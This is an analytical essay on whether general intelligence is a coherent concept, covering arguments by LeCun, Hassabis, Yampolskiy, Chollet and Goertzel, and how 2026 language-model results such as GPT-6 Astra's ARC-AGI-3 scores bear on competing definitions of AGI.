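LeCun's main example concerns the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibers. He imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibers in a fixed but random order. All the information still arrives, but he is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbors, and after the shuffle, signals from neighboring points in the world arrive far apart in the brain. The cortex relies on nearby points usually belonging together, which is true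 of the world but not of all possible inputs.

The example shows that the visual cortex is specialized, but a person has other ways of solving the problem. An engineer who could record from the fibers could flash 20 black-and-white patterns at the eye, enough to give each of a million points its own sequence of light and dark, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The engineer could then read off which fiber belongs to which point and build a second device to put the signals back in order. People regularly use general reasoning in this way to get around the limits of their senses.

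LeCun's other argument counts possible functions. Treat each fiber as either on or off, and consider every device that could look at the fibers and answer yes or no. With two fibers there are 4 possible patterns and 16 possible devices, because each pattern can get either answer. With five fibers there are already more than four billion devices. With a million fibers there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and

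2^(2^1,000,000)

possible devices. LeCun concludes that the visual cortex could compute only a minute fraction of these functions, and that people are therefore "ridiculously specialized".

The count is correct, and it extends to the whole brain. If 10^16 bits were enough to describe a brain completely, brains could compute at most 2^(10^16) different functions, or roughly 2^(2^53), which is a negligible fraction of the total. But the same is true of any computer that could be built. The count therefore shows that nothing is general in this sense, and it does not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. It also gives equal weight to every function, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. Nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of answers with no description much shorter than the list, so nobody could state the task of computing one.

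LeCun replies that people may call something patternless because they can't perceive its pattern. He gives the example of a container of gas. Physicists describe the gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the rest of its molecules' motion as heat. That motion could have a great deal of structure that human minds are not equipped to notice.

Some evidence supports him. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) lists patterns that narrow AI systems have found but unaided people can't detect. Such systems can predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, and recover a password from the sound of typing. These examples are more persuasive than the count because the patterns are real and useful. But people built the systems that found them, so the patterns were not completely out of human reach.

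### The exchange with Hassabis

LeCun returned to the subject in *EP20*, an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck published on December 15, 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialized. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves.

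He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but LeCun said that no robot could yet do what a cat does. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, explained this by describing human ability as a landscape. Arithmetic and memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, because people are strongest at whatever mattered for survival over a long period. The progress of computers is like rising water, which reaches the lowlands first.

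The two examples support different conclusions. Losing to a machine at chess shows a limit on people's performance, not on their scope, since nearly anyone can learn to play. The cat example is about scope. A system that can prove theorems but can't cross a cluttered room has a large gap in its abilities, which is a fair objection to calling it general. But this objection assumes that a system that could do both would be more general, so it can't also show that generality is meaningless.

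Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and a suitably designed one can run any program.

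Hassabis is right that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation, but so could a laptop that has only ever run a chess program. The laptop's hardware is universal in this sense, but its software makes the system as a whole narrow. The appeal to Turing machines also leaves out the limits that make learning difficult. With enough memory and data, a program could learn any of LeCun's functions by storing the right answer for each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns, and few people would call that intelligent. Wang had included limited knowledge and resources in his definition of intelligence to exclude such cases.

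LeCun considers every possible task and assumes a brain of realistic size, while Hassabis assumes a brain with unlimited resources. Neither argument shows how many realistic tasks a system can learn in a realistic amount of time, which is what most people want to know about a supposed AGI.

Hassabis's other argument does address this. He said it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. AGI researchers had already used examples like these against the view that intelligence is a collection of narrow tricks. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a similar reply from LeCun's critics, who say people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with machines such as calculators.

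### Yampolskiy's argument that human-level is not general

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agrees with LeCun that human intelligence isn't general but keeps the idea of AGI. He asks readers to imagine trying a system that a company has announced as human-level AI. It can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number. The company explains that most people can't do the multiplication in their heads either, so the system does perform at human level.

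His argument has three steps:

1. An agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. There are things that other agents can learn and no human can.
3. Therefore humans are not general, and human-level AI is not the same as AGI.

The second step is plausible if it refers to people without computers, as Yampolskiy intends. He suggests testing it by estimating how fast an average person could take in what a task requires and checking whether 120 years would be enough. If 120 years would not be enough, but a computer could learn the task in seconds, the task is out of human reach for practical purposes.

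The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the first is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI, which require a very wide range of tasks rather than everything that any possible agent could learn. It may also be impossible to satisfy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker statement is that any fixed learning procedure fails in some situation where another would succeed. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could avoid this problem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But as Wolpert explains with his two scientists, a fixed rule for choosing among algorithms is also a learning algorithm, so the theorems apply to the combination too. Unless Yampolskiy restricts the range of tasks, nothing can be an AGI in his sense.

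He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that this settles "from definitions" the debate about how quickly AI would pass from one to the other, in favor of a sudden jump. This can't be right, because choosing a definition does not change how fast machines improve. If everyone adopted his definition, a machine that matched people and then took 30 years to surpass them would still take 30 years, and people would just wait longer before calling it an AGI.

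The more modest claim that human-level and general intelligence are different properties does not depend on his definition. A machine could match people at everything they do and still fail at tasks they never attempt. Yampolskiy notes that something similar is already true of animals, since the abilities of dolphins, elephants, mice and humans overlap, but none of these species has all the abilities of the others.

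### Chollet's account: general within a scope

Chollet accepted most of the objection in 2019 but still found the concept of general intelligence useful. He compared the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved, roughly speaking, for running on the East African savanna, but people also swim across lakes, climb Mount Everest and play basketball. People who are good at one of these activities tend to be good at others. An athlete would still die at once on Venus, so this range, though impressive, is tiny compared with the range of environments in the universe.

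He thinks minds follow the same pattern and gives examples of where human thinking fails. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks look much alike, but only the first resembles something our ancestors had to do. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to in four.

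Chollet does not regard this specialization as a defect. People are born with assumptions, which he calls priors. For example, they expect objects to hold together and keep existing, and they expect some things around them to have goals. These assumptions make some things hard to learn, but a learner without any would be in the same position as the program trying to predict the eighth bit.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game. One wins 70 percent of its games after 20 hands of practice, and the other needs 20,000 hands to do as well. By this definition the first is more intelligent, though their skill is now equal. If the second had also started with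 a book of good strategies, it would count as even less intelligent. Generalization difficulty depends on how far the test differs from the practice, so playing well under a new rule is more impressive than playing well with a new deal.

In the formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program" for each task. During training, the program responds to situations, and the system uses the feedback to write a better program. The finished program then handles new situations without the system. This definition attributes intelligence to the system that produces the program, which in Deep Blue's case was mostly a team of engineers, and attributes only skill to the program itself.

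This separation explains why Chollet thinks high scores are poor evidence of intelligence. He describes a table that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by using the response for the closest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but it would generalize no better than it did with less. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its release to the public.

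Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalization by the kind of novelty a system can handle. Local generalization covers novelty its designers anticipated, broad generalization covers unforeseen situations within one area of activity, and extreme generalization covers entirely new areas. Driving requires broad generalization because drivers can always meet a situation that is in no dataset. A teenager usually learns to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, but Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were not enough for a neural network to learn by imitating the right responses.

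A further level, "universality", would cover every task that anyone could practically attempt in our universe. Chollet rejects this as a goal. He reserves "generality" for extreme generalization over tasks within human experience, and admits that this is general only in a limited sense.

His position is very close to the weak reading of the core AGI hypothesis, on which building general systems is a different kind of work. He argues that researchers can improve skill at particular tasks indefinitely without making a system more general, so anyone who wants flexibility has to aim at it directly. But he gives no support to a sharp boundary between narrow and general systems, because he describes general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. To measure flexibility, he designed a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC),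 and researchers later used its successors, including ARC-AGI-3, to test language models.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts Chollet's view that intelligence is only that. A doctor with 40 years of experience who can no longer learn new techniques still makes hard diagnoses, and most people would call that intelligent. Chollet grants that the choice of which tasks to count is subjective. He chooses human tasks because they are the only ones people can meaningfully assess, so a machine that excelled at finding patterns nobody can perceive would get little credit by his measure.

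### How much generality is left

LeCun, Yampolskiy and Chollet all argue well that no system can learn everything. Goertzel had already rejected the idea of such a system when he wrote that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", and the usual definitions of AGI don't require one. They do require that some systems can be more general than others, and none of the arguments refutes this.

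The scopes of two systems are easiest to compare when one system can do everything the other can and more. A person who can learn chess, checkers and bookkeeping has a wider scope than a program that can only play chess, even if the program plays chess better, and we can tell this without deciding how much each task is worth. When two scopes only overlap, as with dolphins and elephants, ranking them requires choosing weights, as in Goertzel's measure of breadth, and people who choose different weights may disagree about the ranking.

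LeCun's enormous count does not affect such comparisons. A village library and a national library each hold a negligible fraction of all possible books, but the national library still has far more books.

LeCun objects partly to the term "AGI" itself. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialized, and he has since helped propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement. He has a point about people who use "general" and "human-level" as synonyms, but a misleading name is not evidence that broad and narrow systems are alike.

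The objection matters more for how researchers look for AGI. Chollet observes that if universal intelligence existed and the brain were an example of it, AI would be a problem with one solution, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it. If human intelligence is instead a broad but specialized ability, there is no single solution, so researchers have to decide which range of tasks they want a machine to handle, and they can always widen it later.

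## 2020 to 2026: what language models did to the core AGI hypothesis

Goertzel wrote in 2023 that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. Large language models ended that agreement because they learn like narrow systems, but people can use them like general ones.

Developers start by training a language model on a single task, predicting each next word in a huge amount of text from the words before it. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable next time. Predicting the next word is as specific a task as playing chess, but the finished model can switch tasks without the rework a narrow system needs. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a user could type three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, and the model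 would usually supply the French. If the user typed three countries with their capitals and then a fourth country, the same model would usually supply the capital, without any reprogramming.

GPT-3 was not what AGI researchers had been imagining either. Its internal numbers stayed fixed after training, so it kept nothing it had learned from the French examples once the conversation ended. It also often got simple arithmetic wrong.

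Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks these models turned out so broad because predicting text takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, as he explained to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. For example, a model continuing "she dropped the wine glass on the stone floor and it" will do better if it has learned that glass breaks. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider set of abilities. Some people with brain damage lose their language but can still do math, play chess and compose music, which shows that language and reasoning are more separate in people. He answers that language models have no such clean separation.

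### The claims of 2023

In 2023, Microsoft researchers with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 declared that it showed "sparks of AGI". Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI. Goertzel pointed out that claiming a system shows sparks of AGI is weaker than calling it an AGI, but stronger than the claims research papers usually make.

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, went further the same year and argued in an essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things they weren't directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view and defends it by separating generality from level of performance. He argues that the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On this view, GPT-4's many mistakes showed that it was a mediocre general intelligence, not a narrow one.

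The weak point in the argument is the phrase "directly trained". A model that was never specifically trained to write limericks about tax law has still been trained on many limericks and a lot of tax law. The training text was so large that nobody could easily tell how much a given success differed from something already in it. LeCun, who had long doubted that any intelligence is general, rejected the whole approach and called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

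### Closed-scope AI and human-capable AGI

Goertzel himself thought that language models are narrow, but that people don't notice because the models' range is broader than any individual human mind's. Since "narrow" sounds wrong for such a system, he proposed the term "closed-scope AI". A closed-scope system may do an enormous number of tasks, but only within a range fixed by its training material, and it can't apply what it has learned in very different contexts. He thought the range for language models was some subset of the tasks exemplified on the Internet.

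Goertzel argues from history that this range is closed. A hundred years ago, nobody had any idea how to do many of the tasks people now describe online, and he expects the Internet of fifty years from now to contain many more that nobody can conceive of today. A model trained on everything people had written by 1900 could presumably compose a sonnet or keep a ledger, but in Goertzel's view it would never make the advance to computer programming that people made.

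This comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one model against all of humanity over a century, and hardly any individual opens up a new field. Goertzel also claims that individual people adapt much better than language models do. That claim is more relevant to whether a single system is general, but the history of new fields isn't evidence for it.

Goertzel's target was "human-capable AGI", a term he preferred to "human-level AI". It means a general intelligence that can also do everything people's intelligence lets them do. The generality requirement matters because a closed-scope system might match people at every job that exists today but fail when the jobs change. Goertzel came close to granting that such a system was possible. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, had proposed judging human-level AI by whether machines could do most of the work people do for pay. Goertzel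 wrote that, by this kind of standard, a language model with a somewhat better grip on reality and the right connections to other equipment could come quite close to human-capable AGI.

### The prediction

Goertzel predicted that incrementally improving language models would be "not a viable approach" to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though he thought the models might still be useful as parts of a larger system. Many newer AGI enthusiasts believed instead that incremental improvements to neural networks would lead to AGI.

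The prediction depends on what counts as incremental, which Goertzel defined fairly carefully. He included chatbots, models fine-tuned for particular kinds of behavior, and models that call outside tools, as long as the language model contributes most of the intelligence and coordinates the rest. He excluded future systems with radically new elements, such as a replacement for backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting a neural network.

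Goertzel's main reason was that language models have the wrong architecture. A group of AGI researchers and cognitive scientists had drawn up a "standard model" of the human mind, with distinct modules for perception and movement, working memory, long-term memory of facts, and long-term memory of skills. The modules interact constantly, which fits Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy. He traced many of language models' faults to missing pieces of such an architecture. The faults he listed included rampant hallucination, limited world modeling and multi-step reasoning, banality, and a lack of self-direction. If a fault comes from a missing piece, enlarging the existing pieces won't fix it, or will fix it only at absurd expense.

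Neural networks had surprised Goertzel before. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from a system in which such abilities must emerge from simpler processes. In 2023 he acknowledged that part of this was no longer true because of language models.

### ARC-AGI-3

If language models can't generalize beyond their training material, they should do badly in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's visual puzzles, tests this with turn-based games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore the game, build a model of how it works, figure out the goal, and plan how to reach it. In such a game, one button might slide a block and another might rotate a wall, and the player would have to discover what each button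 does and what counts as winning. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The benchmark came out in March 2026, and the leading models at first scored about 1 percent, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for the model.

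The two scores differ because ARC Prize connected the same model to the games through two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its input and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward notes that it chose to keep. With the other, called the "provider adapter", the model's internal reasoning also carried over from one request to the next, and the software compacted long conversations so that earlier work stayed usable. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

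| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More effort raises the score a lot with the standard harness but barely changes it with the adapter. A likely explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to keep working out the same things, and more effort partly makes up for this. More effort also costs less in total because the model finishes the games in fewer actions.

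In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that preceded Astra. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for Astra's higher score of 99.9 percent, which seems at most half right. The adapter preserves the model's own work, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies any knowledge of the games. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so 99.9 percent is arguably the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7 percent is the better figure for comparing Astra with its rivals.

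Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, partly by writing the rules of each game in a compact logical shorthand of its own, which it used to track the situation and plan. This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's complaint about limited world modeling, at least for small worlds with exact rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result a vindication and said Astra appeared to be a genuine advance, but added that the key question was how robust this ability is.

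ARC Prize itself warned against treating the score as proof of general intelligence, with good reason. The games in the test were unfamiliar, but the type of game was well known by September, so developers could prepare for it, as entrants in ARC Prize's own 2026 competition did. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56 percent and can run offline. Nobody thinks that entry, which was built for the contest, is an AGI. Yet it did about as well as Astra with the standard harness, though the two results may not be strictly comparable.

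The score also measures how efficiently Astra learns a game after training, which is only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. Astra looks very efficient within a game, but very inefficient once its training is counted. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire Internet first. He said it would be more compact than people and would have read far less, but would learn and reason much better.

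### New proofs

Mathematics challenges the idea of a closed scope more directly. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers. Those problems already had solutions, but in September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was still open. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

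Whether this refutes Goertzel depends on what he means by a closed scope, which he described as "tied to the state of human knowledge" at the time of training. If he means that a model can't produce ideas that nobody had yet, the October proof is a clear counterexample. If he means only that a model is limited to the kinds of task that people have already written about, the proof is consistent with his claim, because the Internet contains many proofs. But that claim is much weaker. Proving theorems, writing software, designing experiments and inventing games are all familiar kinds of task, so a system could transform most of science and still be closed-scope.

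Goertzel had not changed his mind by September 2026. He told Musser that Astra made him more productive but only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He said this before the October proof, and about a model that did not find the Navier–Stokes proof either. But a machine that can do much of an AI researcher's work faster than the researcher is well on the way to being human-capable in that job, whether or not it is creative.

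### Office work, Minecraft and robots

Language models have a weaker record on tasks with no definite answer to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. One was GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of Astra released in November. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. This roughly matches Marcus's prediction that Astra would do best where answers are verifiable and have plenty of trouble with open-ended work in the real world.

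Astra's performance in a long game of Minecraft contrasted in a similar way with its performance on ARC-AGI-3. Minecraft has no fixed levels, and a player can spend weeks gathering materials, building and exploring. In a 141-hour test, Astra spent several hours just farming potatoes after a monster blew it up, according to Tom's Hardware (*'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*). A person who had mastered nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game would probably have found something better to do, but Astra still got further in Minecraft than any other AI system had.

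Robots are a harder test of scope, because language models learn mostly from what people have written down, and people don't write down how to keep their balance or how hard to grip a plate. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practices every task five times and can keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 episodes.

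A household robot that failed about four times in ten would be too unreliable to use, so the result counts against calling the model human-capable. But the test also measures generalization well, because the scenes change between practice and scoring, and 61 is a surprisingly high score for a general-purpose language model. If the scope of these models were as tightly closed as Goertzel believed in 2023, the score should have been near zero, so the result also counts against calling the model closed-scope.

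### September 2026: "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI did not use the term "AGI" in its launch posts for Astra, but its president, Greg Brockman, did. He described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but left others to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". Huang's remarks about AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast had already caused a stir in March, according to Fortune (2026).

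Huang had an obvious interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that Huang's post also advertised the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". As The Next Web says, none of this makes the claim false. The bigger problem is that Huang didn't define AGI, so nobody could check his claim. Brockman used OpenAI's phrase about systems that are generally smarter than humans, which isn't much easier to test. OpenAI also has a standard based on economically valuable work, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark for such work.

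Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed to a test that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had agreed on as the basis of a bet. Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

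- Four are tasks they would expect of ordinary adults, or nearly so: following a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; doing the same for a new novel; writing short biographies and obituaries without making things up; and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solving original puzzles in it.
- Two take expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
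- Four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

Both men agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Ten separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to each task, using up to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is a sensible way to allow for learning while ruling out a machine built for one job. A panel of judges will decide the result. Brundage expects AI to pass and will pay $20,000 to charity if it fails. Marcus will pay $2,000 if it succeeds.

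Passing would be impressive evidence of AGI, but failing would show very little, because the test is too hard in some ways. An ordinary adult could do the first four tasks and perhaps none of the rest. Even a system that did everything except the prize-worthy book, screenplay and discovery would score seven and fail. Forrester likewise objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The test is also too easy in some ways, because it leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The two men left these out because they didn't want the bet to depend on hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

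On September 3, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That count was soon out of date. The Navier–Stokes proof came out five days later, and Astra had put it into computer-checkable form. This is good evidence that AI can do the proof-translation task, although the clarified rules require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. There is also a serious case that the autumn's proofs meet the discovery task, if the judges count mathematics as science. There is no comparable evidence for the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks.

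Forrester, a consultancy, agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived but called it barely competent. It credited Astra with building its own tools, because the model wrote new software libraries during ARC-AGI-3 games, and with learning by itself within a single session, though "the learning dies with the run". But Forrester's standard for this first stage of AGI is a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is very close to what most researchers mean by narrow AI.

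The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that had popularized the term, published the most systematic response on September 10. It compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades instead of adopting one definition, and acknowledged that none of the tests is generally accepted. ARC-AGI-3 provided direct and independent evidence, and Astra scored close to the maximum. The Society had to rely on evidence from previous GPT models for two older tests, Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

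Older proposed tests for AGI show how much of the original idea involved a body. They include the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, which covers all kinds of paid work, and a test in which a robot attends university. Astra's high scores came from mathematics, software and games on a screen. Even on office software, OpenAI reported lower scores of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, though percentages on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The evidence therefore supported a claim of very high performance on a wide but incomplete range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas would have said that language models reached AGI years earlier, while Goertzel would still disagree.

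### Increments or new methods

Goertzel's prediction has not failed outright, because nobody has shown that a language model can do everything people can. But much of his argument for it no longer holds. He blamed the models' limited reasoning and world modeling on their architecture, and both abilities improved greatly in three years. Either developers changed the architecture or these limits had other causes.

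OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, as Marcus complained. It credits "years of research and big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training is the original training method, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Developers also run models inside agent scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in a loop until it finishes a job. The harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 are simple examples of scaffolds.

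Nearly all of this is incremental by the terms Goertzel set in 2023. He explicitly counted fine-tuning and tool use as incremental, and this type of reinforcement learning still adjusts the network by backpropagation. Unless Astra contains something radically new that OpenAI has not disclosed, the approach he called unviable has gone much further than he expected.

There is a case for the other answer, though, because reinforcement learning changes where a model's abilities come from. A model that only predicts text learns from what people have written, but one that is also rewarded for correct answers can discover methods that nobody wrote down, much as a chess program can find new openings by playing against itself. In that case the Internet no longer limits the model's scope, and that limit was the whole basis for calling the model closed. Goertzel could then say that he was right about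 the models of 2023 and that developers got past those models' limits by doing something different. But he listed what would count as different, and reinforcement learning was not on the list.

The evidence is mixed for the weak reading of the core AGI hypothesis, which holds that general systems take a different kind of research. Predicting the next word began as an ordinary narrow problem. Hardly anyone who worked on it early was trying to build a general intelligence, and most AGI researchers had not expected it to produce breadth. But the companies that pushed the method furthest, OpenAI and DeepMind, had AGI as their declared goal from early on, and they trained and tested their models for breadth. Later results also give the weak reading some support. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and models now excel in those areas, while progress in open-ended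 work has been slower. That is what one would expect if getting better at particular tasks did not automatically bring adaptability.

There is less evidence for the strong reading, on which there is a real discontinuity between narrow and general systems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped from about 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months. This could reflect a discontinuity, but a game requires several abilities at once, so gradual improvement in each could also produce such a jump. Astra's scores with the standard harness also rise in steps as its reasoning effort increases, with no sign of a sharp break.

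The difference between the two harnesses is more relevant to the strong reading. Letting Astra keep its reasoning, a small change to the software around the model, raised its score from 62.7 percent to 98.6 percent at the same level of effort. Cognitive synergy predicts that a system with most of the necessary parts will perform far below its potential until it gets one more, and this result fits that prediction. Working memory is also one of the modules in the standard model of the mind, which Goertzel used in his criticism of language models. But the evidence comes from one family of games, and a discontinuity in generality would have to appear across many unrelated tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether giving a model memory that lasts for months would improve its office work, Minecraft play and control of robots together.

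## 2023 to 2026: the objection that the term is too vague to use

Much of the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI comes from people using the term in different ways, and some critics have concluded that researchers should stop organizing their field around it. Those who call the term too vague may mean any of four things: that people define it in incompatible ways, that it has no sharp boundary, that its definitions hide value judgments, or that companies profit from leaving it unclear. These complaints need different answers. For example, an exact pass mark for AGI would give the term a sharp boundary, but choosing what to test would still be a value judgment.

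### Rival definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* defines it as the point where autonomous systems can match or surpass people at intellectual tasks. Goertzel's 2014 account focuses on learning and describes a general system as one that adapts to changes in its goals or circumstances and carries knowledge from one context to another.

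A system could easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A closed-scope system that beat people at nearly every existing job but failed when the jobs changed would have a good claim to be an AGI under the charter, but none under Goertzel's account. A robot with the abilities of a bright six-year-old could learn almost anything but do little paid work, so it would have a good claim under Goertzel's account and none under the charter.

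Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI also depends on the definition. The table adds Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' summary of the definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used in 2023 to argue that AGI had arrived.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Following instructions across many topics, tasks, media and languages | Passes |
| Cognitive | Matching people at intellectual tasks | Passes in mathematics, falls short in office work |
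| Goertzel | Adapting to new goals and contexts | Learns new games quickly, but does not retain what it learned |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Nobody has shown that it does, and much of this work is physical |

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" are thinking of superintelligence, or of whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

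Even a single definition can have several readings. Reuters points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that the only way to measure a system's performance at them may be to put it to work. "Most" is also unclear. Imagine an economy with 30 office workers, who each earn $200,000 a year, and 70 manual workers, who each earn $50,000. A program outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers. The office workers are only 30 percent of the workforce, but they earn $6 million of the $9.5 million total, or 63 percent. The program is an AGI if "most" means most wages, but not if it means most workers. If competition from the program then pushed office pay down to $50,000, the office workers' share of wages would fall to 30 percent, and the same program would no longer be an AGI by the wage measure.

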